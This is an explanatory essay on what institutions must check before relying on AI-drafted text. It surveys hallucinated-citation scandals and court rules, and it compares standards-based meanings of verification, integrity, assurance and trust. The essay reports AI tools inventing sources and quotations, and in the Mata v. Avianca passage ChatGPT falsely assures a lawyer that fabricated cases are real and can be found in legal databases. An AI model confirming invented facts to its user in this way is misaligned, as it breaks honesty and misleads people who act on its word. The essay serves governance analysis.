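# What an institution must verify before relying on AI-written language, and why no accepted threshold exists

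## How institutions come to depend on AI-written text

Courts, hospitals, public agencies and companies rely on written statements that most of their readers never check. A caseworker acts on a colleague's note, and a minister accepts a consultant's review without reading its footnotes. AI systems now draft, translate and summarise some of this text, and readers often cannot spot the errors from the text alone. Institutions must therefore decide what to check before relying on such text, and how accurate it must be before they can check it less. Existing rules and proposals partly settle what to check, but there is no agreed threshold for accuracy.

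### From AI-mediated communication to AI-mediated language

The nearest established research term is AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) as mediated communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages for a communicator. Most of their examples come from private life and office email, such as Gmail's suggested replies or an Airbnb host's profile. They distinguished cases along several dimensions, including magnitude, which runs from a corrected spelling to an entirely new message, and autonomy, the degree to which the system works without the sender's supervision. They excluded conversations with assistants like Siri, which represent no other person, and algorithms that only rank or filter what people write.

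The definition fits institutions imperfectly because it is about one person addressing another. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) extends it slightly, to a teacher who speaks for the school when sending AI-assisted feedback and is accountable for the assessment in it. *IMAGINE* (2022), a model of media effects, includes the criticism that the definition covers only how a message is made and ignores how it is received. That is slightly unfair, since Hancock and colleagues asked whether a tool serves the sender or the receiver, and imagined software that would help receivers spot lies. Still, neither account easily covers a text that is filed and first read carefully three years later.

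AI-mediated language, a wider term than AI-written text, means text or speech that an AI system has generated, translated, summarised or substantially rewritten before a person or institution uses it. The term covers a machine-written summary of a phone call, even if nobody sends the summary to anyone, but not a memo in which only the spelling was corrected. An institution relies on such language when it acts on a statement, or lets others act on it, without independently confirming that the statement is true.

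### Issuing, receiving and filing

An institution may issue AI-written text, receive it, or file it as a record. Which of these it does largely determines who is harmed by an error and who could have found it.

Suppose a city council sends a parking fine notice drafted by an AI system, and the notice gives the wrong last day for an appeal. A driver who believes it loses the chance to appeal. The council could have compared the notice with the case file, which it already had.

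A ministry that receives a consultant's review is in a worse position, because it usually has only the finished text and whatever sources the consultant chose to cite. If a language model wrote part of the review and misstated the law, the ministry bases its decision on that error and harms people who will never read the document. Judges face the same problem when lawyers submit invented case law.

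When an institution files AI-written text, an error in it can cause harm long afterwards. For example, a housing association might store an AI summary of a tenant's call that covers her rent arrears but omits her remark that the flat smelled of gas. The next officer to open the file would see no reason to send anyone round. Errors in AI-written clinical notes can affect patients in the same way. Staff can check the summary against a recording of the call only until the association deletes the recording.

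The positions also combine. A department that puts a consultant's report on its own website has received the text and issued it.

### Why good form used to count as evidence

Readers who could not check a document used to judge it by whether it looked competently made. To produce ten pages of correctly styled footnotes, somebody had to find the sources and copy out their details, and might also have read them. Neat footnotes were therefore evidence of work and, more weakly, of truth. The inference was never safe, because people have always cited books they had not opened. But faking a long, well-referenced review took much of the effort of writing a real one, so few people did it.

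In *Trust and Generative AI in Organizational Communication and Culture* (2026), Whitson, Ghose and Allen point out that readers tend to trust clear, confident, professional writing, and that generative AI supplies those qualities with little effort from the sender. A reader who does not know the sender may have only tone and structure to judge by. In 2020, Hancock and colleagues suggested that cues in language might "lose their diagnosticity" once receivers understood that AI was altering them. They also suggested that readers might continue to hold the sender responsible, much as they blame the writer rather than the spellchecker for a misspelling. Both can happen in an institution, where a department can hold its consultant responsible for every footnote even if it cannot tell from the footnotes' appearance whether they are accurate.

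Writers also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites experiments in which recipients trusted a sender less after learning that AI was involved, because they took its use as a sign of low effort and insincerity. Writers who say nothing avoid this loss of trust, since readers still assume the text reflects the writer's own effort.

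### Hallucination, omission and groundedness

A hallucination is content that an AI system presents as fact but that is invented or not supported by the source. For example, a letter tells a claimant that she missed an interview on 3 March, but her file shows no interview. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the AI-written text leaves out, such as the smell of gas. Groundedness is the degree to which the sources cited for a text exist and contain what the writer attributes to them. A report is poorly grounded if it cites a real press release for a claim the release does not contain.

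A claim can be grounded in a source and still be false. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary on AI errors, classes this as a hallucination, a falsehood stated confidently but without intent to deceive. Yet the citation would pass a groundedness check, since the article existed and described the bees. Checking citations also cannot reveal omissions, because omitted information has no citation to check.

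### Deloitte Australia, 2025

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). Of 141 entries in the original reference list, 14 were missing from the corrected version that DEWR published in October, by the count of Ars Technica in *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* (2025). Deloitte returned a little over A$97,000, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. (The US$290,000 that some outlets give as the refund is the price of the whole contract in US dollars.)

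In a letter dated 2 September 2025, which the Australian Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte explained how the errors occurred. After finishing its review, the team used AI tools for two publishing tasks. It gave a tool the full source list and the draft citations, with a prompt to complete the citations according to a style guide. It also entered a prepared summary of a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and asked for a shorter one. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In her apology that October, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) wrote more bluntly that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

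Deloitte had the first chance to catch these errors. The team still had the source list it had given the tool, and comparing that list line by line with the output should have exposed any title the tool had added or altered. Deloitte placed the quotation at paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, and anyone who opened the orders would have seen that those paragraphs don't exist.

DEWR also came close to catching the invented sources. On 1 July, three days before the report's final date, an official emailed Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included footnote links leading to "page not found" errors, according to papers that DEWR (2025) released. The papers don't connect those links to the invented sources, and several of the other links only had a stray space in the address. But someone was already checking footnotes, if only to see whether the links worked. After the press exposed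 the errors, DEWR staff went through the references one at a time and wrote "Unable to find" against several of them, a check that would have stopped the report if they had done it in the first days of July.

A DEWR spokesman said that, despite the errors, the substance of the review stood and its recommendations were unchanged. A critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) replied that nobody could trust recommendations with such a foundation. ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»* (2025) recounts a complaint from Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney researcher who exposed the errors, that the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. His complaint holds even if DEWR is right. If the recommendations survive the loss of 14 references, those references did not support them, and a reader who was reassured by them was mistaken. DEWR had to post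 a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

### KPMG, June 2026

Most of KPMG's faulty citations referred to real sources. In October 2025 the firm published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a study of customer service with case studies of companies using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the study's 45 citations. Five cited a real source accurately, 28 cited a real source but got its details wrong, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. About half of the cited claims appeared to be fake or misattributed.

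GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it gains from finding bad citations. But Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, describes separate support from Transport for London, the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and the Swiss national railway, which each told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. KPMG withdrew the study in June 2026.

GPTZero's item-by-item verdicts show that a cited source can exist without supporting the claim. Its investigators matched 33 citations to a likely source, and found that 12 of the sources fully supported the text, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim. One citation gave the correct title of a real article about UBS, but the article did not describe the AI agents that KPMG had cited it for. For a claim about AI agents at the East Japan Railway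 Company, the best match was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. A citation about Škoda's voice assistant had the wrong title and date, but the matching page supported the claim.

A search for titles would therefore have missed the problem with the UBS claim, but anyone who opened the cited page before publication and looked for the stated fact would have caught it. KPMG's own rules seem to have required this check, since the firm told City AM that it expects staff to "validate content and verify independent sources". The study stayed online for about eight months. By the time it came down, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing them.

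The other two Big Four accounting firms had similar cases that summer. EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May, and GPTZero flagged fabricated citations in four PwC Middle East reports, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026).

### Government documents

Governments have also published such text under their own names. *Five Times AI Hallucinations Embarrassed Governments* (Bhattacharya, 2026), written for the technology outlet Rest of World in May, collects five cases, including the Australian report.

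The most serious case was South Africa's draft national AI policy. Cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026, according to the commentator johanosteyn's *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*. The law firm Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) reports that the communications department published the draft on 10 April and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April. AI invented at least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography, according to the civil rights group Article One. Apparently nobody in the department or cabinet looked up the titles. They should have been checked before 25 March, while a correction would still have been private.

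In May 2025 the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that do not exist. Some of its web addresses contained the string "oaicite", which often indicates that a writer used ChatGPT. A plain text search before release would have found the string. The White House press secretary attributed the errors to "formatting issues", the same phrase the Australian official had used about the broken links. Malatsi, by contrast, called his department's errors "not a mere technical issue", The Next Web reported.

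In one 2025 threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. Opening every link before publication would have caught the errors, but an editor who checked only a handful could easily have missed them all. In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador received a 526-page health report from Deloitte that contained fake citations (Fortune, 2025). The province has since moved its first check to the tender stage, where bidders must disclose every intended use of AI.

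All of these cases came to light through citations, which probably reflects how outsiders find errors more than which errors are common. Anyone can look up a cited source, but a journalist has nothing to follow when a wrong figure has no footnote or a sentence is missing.

### A benefits office

Most institutional text has no footnotes and only one outside reader. An imaginary benefits office sends 10,000 AI-drafted decision letters a month. Each letter contains 12 factual statements, including the date of the claim, the income the office counted, the rule it applied, the weekly payment and the appeal deadline. The claimant's file holds the evidence for all 12, so a caseworker can check each one against it and mark it right or wrong.

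The claimant has no such file and sees only her own letter. She may not know the rules well enough to notice that the office has counted her income twice. If the appeal date is wrong, she finds out when the tribunal turns her away. Even if all 12 statements are correct, the letter can harm her by leaving out a hardship payment she could have claimed.

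## What verification, integrity, assurance and trust each mean

A caseworker who has checked all 12 statements in a benefits letter against the claimant's file may say she has verified the letter. A software supplier may also say it has verified the letter because it can prove which model wrote it, even though nobody at the company has seen the file. Engineers, security specialists, auditors and philosophers define words such as verification, integrity, assurance and trust fairly exactly, but in different ways. A contract that uses one of these words without defining it may guarantee much less than its readers think.

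### Verification and validation

Systems engineering distinguishes verification from validation. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation is the same kind of confirmation for "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". Both definitions appear in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an informal compilation for ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee. Their earlier report TR 24028, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2022), defines the terms more simply. Verification shows that the developers built the system correctly, and validation shows that it was the right system to build.

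The benefits office might specify that all 12 statements in a letter must match the claimant's file. A caseworker then verifies the letter by checking each statement. To validate the letters, the office would need a different test, such as giving a few to claimants and seeing whether they can work out how much they will receive and how long they have to appeal. A letter could match the file and still fail that test, for example by counting the appeal period from a date the claimant doesn't know.

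Verification shows only that a product conforms to its specification, according to a note to the ISO/IEC definition. If an employer reported the wrong income and the office filed it, a letter that repeats the figure still passes. Verification also can't detect omissions in the specification.

The terms "verification" and "validation" are not always used as ISO and IEC define them. The 2004 edition of standard 1012, from the engineering body IEEE, gave two definitions of validation. One was evaluating a system to determine whether it "satisfies specified requirements" (IEEE, 2005), which is almost exactly what ISO and IEC call verification. The current edition separates conformity to requirements from satisfying the intended use and the users' needs, much as ISO and IEC do (IEEE, 2025). When KPMG said that it expects staff to "validate content and verify independent sources", it probably meant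 "check" both times. An institution that wants a particular check from a supplier should therefore name the two things to compare, such as the letter and the file. A draft specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives guidance on both checks for AI systems.

### Verifiability and authenticity

In *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, Project VAIL uses "verifiability" to mean the ability to prove that a model process is authentic. The model's operator supplies a proof that an output came from the model it claims to have used, and the user checks that proof. The operator can produce the proof in two main ways. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that the operator ran a particular model correctly, without revealing the model's internal values. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer's hardware that can certify which program it ran.

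Such a proof can be valuable. Suppose the benefits office tests a model on a thousand old cases and is satisfied, but the supplier later switches to a cheaper model without telling anyone. The test results would no longer apply to the letters going out, and the office would discover the switch if it demanded proof. Project VAIL makes this argument for loan approvals and the deployment of military resources, where decisions should come from the models tested for that purpose.

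Even if the tested model writes the wrong deadline, the proof of its identity is still valid. Project VAIL treats accuracy as a separate matter. A supplier that sells "verifiable AI" in this sense makes no promise about the content.

Authenticity has a similar limit. The ISO/IEC vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines it as the "property that an entity is what it claims to be". A letter from the benefits office is authentic if it came from that office, even if what it says is false. The international standard for records management, ISO 15489, requires a little more. An organisation must be able to prove that an authentic record is what it purports to be, and that the purported author created or sent it at the purported time.

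AI drafting complicates authorship. If an AI-drafted letter goes out under the name of a caseworker who never opened it, the office sent it, but she is not its author in the ordinary sense. Whether the letter is authentic depends on what her name is meant to show. A watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as machine-made, would help establish where the words came from but not whether they are true.

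### Integrity

Integrity is one of three basic aims in computer security, along with confidentiality and availability. ISO/IEC gives two definitions of it. Under the narrow definition, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authority since they were created, transmitted or stored. The wide definition is "accuracy and completeness". A letter that gives the wrong deadline but reaches the claimant exactly as the office sent it has integrity only under the narrow definition.

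The narrow kind is easier to test. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex from the European Defence Agency, suggests several methods, including hashing. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of a file, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. The codes will almost certainly differ if someone has changed the deadline in the meantime, but comparing them won't reveal a deadline that the AI system got wrong before the first calculation.

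A hash also cannot show whether a summary is faithful to its source. The recording of the housing association tenant's call and the AI summary of it are separate files. Both can remain unaltered for years even though the summary omits the smell of gas she mentioned.

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, define integrity broadly enough to cover her case. Their definition includes accurate collection from a trustworthy source, with nothing important missing and no change as the data move between formats. They even count the "undo" button as a primitive integrity measure. Because their definition covers the source, it already addresses one reader's objection that unaltered information from an unauthenticated source isn't trustworthy, though the objection is fair against the narrow definition. The drawback of their definition is that no single check can establish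 everything it includes, so an office that adopts it still has to decide who compares the summary with the recording.

People and organisations also have integrity in a moral sense. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a list of five elements of trustworthiness: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity. A benefits office shows moral integrity if it keeps to its principles when they are inconvenient, for instance by writing to everyone who received a wrong deadline even though most would never have noticed the error. No test of the office's data would show this kind of integrity, and even a thoroughly honest office can send out letters that contain false information.

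### Integrity levels

Engineers also use "integrity level" for a grade that determines how much checking a system needs. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 had an example scheme with four levels. Software belonged at level 4 if its failure would have grave consequences, such as loss of life, that nothing could mitigate, and at level 1 if the consequences would be negligible. Each level had a minimum set of tasks, which engineers had to carry out more rigorously at higher levels. At level 4, for example, they might formally document a hazard analysis covering failures in each module, while at level 3 they might consider only significant failures and record them informally.

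Two of the edition's rules would suit AI-mediated language well, although IEEE wrote them for software. Under the first, a system takes the highest level of any of its parts. Of the 12 statements in a benefits letter, the appeal deadline may do the most damage if it is wrong, so it would set the level for the whole letter. Under the second, a tool that inserts or translates code takes the level of whatever it affects. By analogy, the AI tool that completed Deloitte's citations should have been checked as thoroughly as the review itself.

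The scheme does not specify a level for a benefits letter. IEEE left the buyer, the supplier, the developer and independent authorities to agree on one, and did not require anyone to use its example. It also warned that meeting the standard's criteria does not automatically prevent loss of life or financial or social loss.

Even the meaning of an integrity level varies. IEEE used it to represent the importance of the software to its user. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary of the 15026 series of standards, defines it as the degree of confidence that a system meets a stated requirement for reducing risk. Importance and confidence usually rise together, since people want to be surer of important things, but an office can know that a letter is important without knowing whether it is right. ISO/IEC/IEEE do not define "integrity" on its own because, they note,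 the relevant communities have not agreed on a definition that fits this use.

### Assurance

In engineering, assurance means "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", as ISO/IEC/IEEE define it, whereas in everyday English it means a promise, which someone can make without evidence. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a property and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated period and under stated conditions.

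Engineers use the term "assurance case" for a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The claim must be specific. For example, an office that uses AI to write letters about housing support might claim that from January to June, at least 99% of them will give the correct appeal deadline, provided that the claimant's file is complete. Claiming only that the letters are reliable would be too vague. The office would also have to state how sure it needs to be that the claim is true. Its evidence might be a sample of letters that caseworkers have checked, and its argument would have to include a reason to think that the sampled letters resemble the rest. If caseworkers had picked the easy cases, the argument would fail even if they had checked every sampled letter perfectly.

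The 99% figure is arbitrary. ISO/IEC/IEEE require a claim to contain limits but let others choose them. They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so an engineer can't look it up. They also exclude the details of how to measure a property and the assurance of ongoing services, such as an office sending 10,000 letters every month.

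Auditors divide assurance into two levels, reasonable and limited. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, an auditor examines information that someone has prepared and reports a conclusion about it. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and a higher risk.

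The wording of the auditor's conclusion shows which grade of assurance she has given. Suppose the office states that its letters gave the correct deadlines last year. With reasonable assurance, she writes that in her opinion the statement is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, she writes only that nothing has come to her attention to make her believe the statement is materially wrong. A hurried reader could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

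Neither grade corresponds to a percentage. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable. An error is material if it could influence the decisions of the people using the information, so errors that harm a few individuals may not count. If 20 of last year's 120,000 letters had the wrong deadline, the auditor might well accept the office's statement even though 20 people might have lost their appeals.

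In AI policy, "assurance" has a looser meaning. The British government's *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2024) uses it for measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, which could describe anything from a bias test to a full certification. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, use it for showing that a system complies with the European Union's AI Act. They propose arguing that the system meets seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. These requirements come from guidelines that the European Commission's expert group published in 2019, and the final Act mentions them only as non-binding principles, so showing that a system meets them does not by itself establish compliance.

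Stettinger and colleagues also borrow an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, it might be dry motorways in daylight. For the benefits office, it could be letters in English about a single benefit. Evidence from inside that domain gives no assurance about a letter in Polish.

### Trust and reliance

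The philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People rely on many things they do not trust, including other people's habits and fears. When they trust someone, they depend on that person's goodwill and are vulnerable if it is absent. Kant's neighbours, according to a well-known story, set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without betraying them, because they were relying on his habit rather than his goodwill.

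On this account, a claimant can rely on a language model as she relies on a clock. Any trust she has is in the office, which owes her some care in getting its letters right. If a letter gives the wrong deadline, the office has let her down, whatever software wrote it.

Standards writers use "trust" to mean something closer to what Baier calls reliance. TR 24028, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder is confident that a system "will behave as intended". The definition doesn't mention goodwill. So a survey that finds staff trust an AI tool has probably measured how well they expect it to perform.

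People can also rely on a statement, in the sense of acting on it without checking it, even when they have little confidence in it. A caseworker with 200 letters to approve in an hour may seriously doubt the drafting tool and still send every letter. She relies on the tool without trusting it in either sense. Lawyers often also ask whether the reliance was reasonable, which can affect who is held responsible for a false statement.

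Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, argues that institutions worry too much about being trusted and too little about deserving it. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) she points out that trust is valuable when people place it in trustworthy agents and harmful when they place it in untrustworthy ones. Polls of how much people trust an institution are therefore of little use unless someone also finds out whether it is honest, competent and reliable. On her view, an office that wants claimants to trust its letters should first get the letters right, and then give claimants evidence they can judge for themselves.

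A passage in TR 24028 illustrates her worry. The text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards distinguishes physical, cyber and social trust. Physical trust can come from tests, such as a car's roadworthiness inspection, and cyber trust concerns the security of computer systems. Social trust among people with no technical knowledge might depend less on objective verification than on "a subjective pedagogical explanation" of how the system behaves. That may well be how people come to trust a system, but a good explanation would also raise their trust in a bad one.

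### Trustworthiness

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", which is broad enough to apply to a model, a letter or a ministry. Their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, reached this wording by gathering contributions and identifying what they had in common.

The drawback of this broad definition is that it depends on what people expect. If claimants have learnt to expect a wrong deadline in one letter out of 50, and the office can prove from its records that it does no worse, its letters are trustworthy by this definition. The office could make them count as more trustworthy by lowering expectations. Stakeholders also expect different things. Under TR 24028, they include anyone who affects a decision, is affected by it or believes they are. The claimant and the manager who wants the letters out by Friday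 are both stakeholders, and the definition does not rank their expectations.

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, some researchers treat trustworthiness as an objective attribute of a thing, as O'Neill does, and others treat it as an impression formed by the person judging that thing. Mehrotra and colleagues searched papers from two AI ethics conferences from 2018 to 2025 and found 241 that used the word. They kept 43 after screening and dropped the rest, including those that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. They concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those who have the power to define it.

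The difference affects how to design a test. The office could measure an impression by asking claimants whether they find its letters trustworthy, but well-written false letters might score very well. Measuring the attribute requires someone to check the letters against the files.

### Lists of properties without amounts

Because the definition is so general, standards bodies break trustworthiness down into properties. TR 24028 gives 12 examples: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. Accuracy is covered only indirectly, through integrity, which the report defines as protecting accuracy and completeness. The 2022 vocabulary added accuracy, controllability and robustness. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has seven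 groups of characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. None of the three lists includes completeness as a separate property.

Standards define the properties differently. TR 24028 defines accountability as the ability to trace actions to a particular entity, which a good log file could provide. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the state of being accountable, under an allocated responsibility. An office could therefore call itself accountable under the first definition because its software records which model wrote each letter, even if no staff member has to answer for any of the letters.

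A list of properties also does not specify how much of each is enough. ISO/IEC TR 24028 excludes "levels of trustworthiness" from its scope. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement. This is defensible, since a threshold that suited hospital discharge notes would be unlikely to suit parking fines. But an institution can adopt any of these lists in full and still not know whether one wrong deadline in a hundred letters is acceptable.

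Unlike most lists, the European Defence Agency annex tries to give a metric for each property, but the TAID Working Group wrote "METRICS: None" for 15 of its 47 entries. Some of these gaps are understandable, since sovereignty has no unit of measurement and certification is more a process than a quantity. The other entries without metrics include usability, observability, autonomy, causality and quality, which the annex defines as "fitness for use".

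The most awkward gap is the lack of a way to measure predictability, the property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output. This is nearly what an institution needs in order to rely on AI-written text. The gap also conflicts with the definition of trustworthiness in the 2022 vocabulary, where ISO/IEC explain that expectations must be met verifiably and that this includes measurability. Until predictability can be measured, it can't count towards trustworthiness in that sense.

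Where the annex supplies a metric, it doesn't set a pass mark. Availability, for example, is the average time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the average time to recovery. A system that runs for an average of 99 hours before failing and takes an average of one hour to recover has an availability of 99%. The benefits office could accept that, because an hour's delay would hardly matter to a batch of letters, but an air-defence unit might need better. For accuracy, the annex recommends the "accuracy formula" and a table of right and wrong classifications, but gives no limit on errors.

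### Three letters from the benefits office

Three imaginary letters show what each word covers. The first is authentic but false. The office sent it and nobody has altered it, but it gives the appeal deadline as 14 March when the real one is 4 March. The second is true but of unknown origin. It carries the office's letterhead and all 12 of its statements match the file, but the office has no record of sending it. The third is accurate in every sentence but omits the hardship payment that the claimant could have had.

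| Check | Authentic but false | True, origin unknown | Accurate but misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Pass | Not established | Pass |
| Integrity as unaltered data | Pass | Cannot tell | Pass |
| Integrity as accuracy and completeness | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Verification of the 12 statements against the file | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Validation as a decision letter the claimant can act on | Fail | Fail | Fail |

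The false letter is inaccurate, and a caseworker who compared it with the file would find the error. Proof of the letter's origin, such as a signature, a matching hash or Project VAIL's evidence of which model wrote it, wouldn't reveal the error. Such proof might even do harm by persuading the claimant that she doesn't need to check the date with anyone.

The problem with the letter of unknown origin is authenticity. Its statements are true, but the claimant has no grounds for confidence in them, and so no assurance. If she rings the office and confirms each statement, she can act on what the office tells her. Without that call, she can't count on anybody to honour the letter. Authenticity is an issue only because the letterhead names a source. An anonymous note with no stated source would instead raise the question of provenance, meaning where a text came from and who has handled it since.

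The misleading letter is the hardest to catch because it passes the check the office performs. Only the wide definition of integrity covers the failure directly, because it includes completeness. Validation covers it if somebody asks whether the letter includes what claimants need to know. All three letters are untrustworthy, so calling this one untrustworthy wouldn't help the office decide whether to correct a date, trace a sender or add a paragraph. The office could add a thirteenth item to its checklist, requiring each letter to mention every payment open to the claimant. Caseworkers could then verify that item like the rest, if the file showed which payments were open to her.

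## The checks that courts and hospitals already require

The benefits office can decide what its caseworkers check. Lawyers and American hospitals have less freedom, because rules already require them to check some of the AI-written text they use. Each rule can be described by what triggers the check, what must be checked, who checks it, what record the check leaves, and what happens after a failure.

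### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023 a lawyer in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca in a New York federal court filed a brief, written with ChatGPT, that cited six cases that did not exist. When he had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it replied that they were and that he could find them on Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of American law. He did not open either database, as 정 (2026) recounts in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, a South Korean column on AI and law. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction.

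*Mata v. Avianca* was the first prominent American case of its kind, and the judge decided it under an existing rule. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what lawyers certify when they sign a filing. The judge saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules gave lawyers "a gatekeeping role". The Nebraska Supreme Court later quoted this passage in *Prososki v. Regan*. Whoever signed the filing was responsible for checking it, and asking ChatGPT again did not count as a check, because a system that has invented a case can just as easily confirm that the case is real.

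### Florida's Rule 2.515(d)(2)

Some judges then wrote rules that applied only to AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers either to keep AI out of a filing or to have a human lawyer check it "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. The online tracker Legal AI Governance reports that since December 2024 the federal court in Nebraska has required every brief to include a certificate that either nobody used generative AI or a human signatory verified the result.

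Several of Florida's judicial circuits also required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate, but the details varied. On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re* (2026), called these local orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created. It barred lower courts from imposing such requirements and amended a rule that covers every document filed in the state's courts.

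Under the old version of Rule 2.515(d)(2), anyone who signed a filing represented that they had read it, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds to support it, and that they were not filing it to cause delay. Since 15 June 2026, the signer has also represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI, and it requires no record other than the signature. If the representation is false, the court may impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the proceedings, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard.

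The court's main stated reason for the change was uniformity. A rule about citations also means judges don't have to decide what counts as using AI, which is difficult when ordinary search engines put AI summaries above their results. The rule also covers lawyers who invent cases without AI, which misleads the court just as badly. But judges no longer learn which filings AI helped to write, so they can't check those more closely.

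In the new wording, the phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge" covers the grounds for a filing but not its citations. A lawyer who honestly relied on a careless colleague's false citations has therefore still made a false representation, although the court can choose not to punish it.

The phrase "accurately cited" is less clear, and the Florida court did not define it. It might mean only that the name, volume and page number are right, or that the case says what the filing claims. A lawyer could give a perfect reference to a real custody decision but cite it for a point the judges never considered. The older requirement of good grounds may cover that error, but only to the best of the lawyer's knowledge.

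### Nebraska: lawyers who deny using AI

The meaning of "accurately cited" would have mattered in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 20 March 2026. The court published a chart of 20 authorities that the husband's lawyer had cited wrongly. It marked four as fictitious cases and six as incorrect citations. The other ten were real cases, statutes and court rules, but the lawyer's brief contained invented quotations from them or misstated what they said. A clerk who confirmed only that each authority existed and had the right reference would have passed these ten.

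A hurried search might not expose an invented case. One of the four fictitious cases was called *Kennedy v. Kennedy*, which is also the name of a real, unpublished decision from the same year. Someone who searched a database for the name would have found a case, but not one that supported the argument.

The husband's lawyer denied using AI. He blamed sloppy copying from Westlaw, a cracked laptop screen and the filing of the wrong draft. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that a lawyer's duties were the same "whether using AI or not", so it did not decide whether he had used it. It also accepted that a lawyer who fails to review a brief adequately can count as "knowingly" making a false statement. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. It did look for plain errors in the divorce ruling but found none. The lawyer was suspended from practice in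 April, according to Legal AI Governance.

The same court applied the duty again in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer's brief cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the cases got there, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write the section citing them. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) notes that the court never established where the citations came from. The court removed them and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

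A certificate like the one Nebraska's federal court uses might have missed this error, because a lawyer who sincerely believed that nobody had used AI could certify that without checking further. The state court imposed a duty to verify regardless of that belief.

### South Korea's proposals

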